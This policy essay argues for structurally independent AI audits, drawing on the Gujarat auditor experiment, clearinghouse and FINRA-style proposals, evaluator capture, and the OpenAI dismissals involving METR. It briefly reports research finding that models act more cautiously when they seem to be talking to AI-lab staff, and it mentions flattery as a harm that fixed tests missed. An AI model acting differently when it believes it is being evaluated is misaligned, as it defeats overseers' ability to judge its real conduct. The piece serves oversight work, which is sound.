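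Under the old system, auditors reported many false figures. They said that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust that damage people's lungs. Independent technicians repeated the measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful at the factories that hadn't chosen them. So the old system's problem wasn't mainly that it attracted dishonest auditors.

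Average factory emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical factory's distance from the average. The overall drop was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most reason to fear the regulator once it knew their true emissions. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random throughout the state.

This is much better evidence than an anecdote about Enron, because the factories were split into two groups at random and the outcomes included pollution itself. It doesn't show which part of the reform helped most, because random assignment of auditors, central payment, rechecks and, later, the accuracy bonus were tested together. A government that copied only the central payment might see much less benefit.

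AI is also harder to audit than a chimney, because two technicians with the same instrument should get almost the same reading, while two clinicians may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was dangerous. Rechecks would still catch gross dishonesty. If an auditor passed an assistant that gives a dangerous reply in 1 of 100 crisis conversations, a second team that repeated 1,000 of those conversations would expect to find about ten dangerous replies.

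Gujarat also had many auditors to draw from. But perhaps only a handful of organisations can now evaluate a frontier model, and most have worked with several of the developers. If two of four evaluators have to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, a draw between the remaining two is hardly random. For everyday harms the pool could be much larger, since hospitals and universities have many people who can judge medical advice or a conversation about self-harm.

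### Separating the money from the choice

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system for AI similar to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from the AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay, but they could no longer choose an auditor who had been lenient before. The fees would also give new auditing firms some income while they build a reputation.

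The federation wants private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But its clearinghouse would also need government oversight, so a president who wanted lenient audits could pressure the people who assign auditors. Doing so would be harder than getting a finished report softened, particularly if the clearinghouse chose auditors at random and in public.

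The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness because, as with any voluntary scheme, the companies most likely to join are those that expect to do well. Lawmakers could change this by accepting only audits from the clearinghouse, for example under the Illinois act. Insurers could also change this by charging companies less if an accredited independent auditor has checked their product.

Koivula and Tlaie suggested a simpler version in 2025. The companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a few years, before they grow too comfortable with a client. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI. A company that invested $100 billion would owe $50 million a year, five times CAISSI's budget. They compare this to what large American companies already pay their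 financial auditors.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers in the US. FINRA's members pay for it, but nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join, so a broker that dislikes its examiner can't switch to another organisation. FINRA can fine or expel members. The government's Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

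An AI body with these powers could stop a release, because expulsion would mean losing the right to sell to the public. Without a law requiring membership, companies could leave. The body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which has more than 3,000 firms and doesn't depend much on any one of them for its budget. If the six signatories of the accord funded an AI body equally, each would provide a sixth of its budget.

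FINRA's record also shows the risk of a narrow scope. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member for years while he ran one of the largest frauds in history. FINRA said in its defence that the fraud took place in his investment advice business, which it didn't supervise. A body set up to oversee frontier models might likewise say that it wasn't responsible for a companion app built on an older model.

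Under the accord, the leading developers agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that governments might later turn these into law, Mascellino reports. Companies have a lot of the knowledge needed to write a good standard. But they are also competitors, and if they agreed among themselves on when anyone may release a product, they could break competition law or set conditions that only the largest companies can meet. An independent organisation that consults them would carry less of that risk.

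### Jobs, access and friendship

Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer removes one source of pressure on the auditor. Other pressures remain, and some affect even non-profit evaluators that charge no fee.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in it. Its check on employment misses people who recently worked or consulted for the company or are waiting for a job offer from it. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also doesn't address future access, which may be what an evaluator wants most. A developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite its writers back. Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with a hypothetical evaluator who is assessing his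 sister's company with their father's money while she offers him a job.

He writes as a hostile critic, and the loopholes he describes don't prove that anyone has slanted a report. But it is easy to find people who have moved between the two sides. Since work on *Trust but Verify* finished, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either job influenced the report. People with these skills have few places to work, and many of the best-paid jobs are at the companies they might have to judge. A ban on moving to a company within a year or two of auditing it would help, though evaluators would then have to pay more to attract anyone.

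Evaluators can also protect themselves by depending less on developers. A member of Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, wrote in the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would be a "bummer" but wouldn't threaten the organisation's existence. The same loss would threaten the existence of an organisation that only evaluates unreleased models.

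Placing evaluators inside the company gives them better access but also increases the social pressure on them. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic says it won't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it may redact proprietary information. Edwards expects arguments over redactions to be political and commercial. A third party, such as a retired judge, could decide disputed redactions.

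An evaluator with a staff account may get different answers than an ordinary user would. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who they seemed to be talking to. The models tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but a reviewer interested in mass use should run much of the testing through ordinary accounts.

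### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator depends on what the company's own staff will tell it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned METR, an outside evaluator.

The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated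 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, and an employee can send an evaluator something he shouldn't. But OpenAI's remaining employees have now seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over such information. Some will probably be more careful about what they tell METR next time, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

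Clear rules for sharing information would have helped both sides. An evaluator who has to get every document through the legal department will see only what that department wants to show. The contract could state which information staff may share without asking and which secure channel they should use, and forbid punishing anyone who follows the rules. Koivula and Tlaie want a similar protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. The accord could easily have included such a rule.

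### When an honest audit is still useless

New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. In 2024, researchers checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Some of the other employers no doubt had no such tool, but outsiders could not tell which ones.

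The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses this law as an example of a scope too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An outside assessment is worth having only if it examines the ways harm is most likely to arise and the harms that affect the most people. Otherwise, the Center warns, it may do more to protect AI companies than the public. A company can show a certificate to customers and courts, whatever the certificate covers.

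By those conditions, the accord and the Illinois act would be poor tools for reviewing a mass-market product, even with honest auditors, because both focus on catastrophes. A company could still advertise that an independent auditor had checked its safety, and few parents would ask which risks the audit covered.

A good standard also has to be specific enough to act on. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) observed that testing against a set benchmark or requirement is particularly good at forcing a response, such as a repair or a refusal to let a product onto the market. Broader investigation is better at showing that established tests miss something. Reviewers of mass products need both, since a fixed test for dangerous replies about suicide would never have detected flattery.

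Academics whom no developer hired currently do much of the broader investigation. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" and argued that outside evaluators can look more deeply and broadly. For example, OpenAI didn't choose the Mount Sinai doctors who found the broken crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, and they didn't need its approval to publish.

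Academics have this freedom, but their access is poor. They usually get a product when everyone else does, so they can't prevent harm in the first weeks after release. A company that dislikes their methods can also close their accounts for breaking its terms of service. In 2024 a large group of researchers asked developers for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or ban people who test a product in good faith and report what they find responsibly.

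A law on mass release could require that promise from every company above the user threshold. It could also require the company to give a few dozen academic testers access some weeks before launch. A body such as the clearinghouse would choose the testers, and they would be free to publish once the product was out. They would need only ordinary accounts, so they would cost the company very little. The paid auditor would then know that outsiders were about to test the same product and might expose problems the audit had missed.
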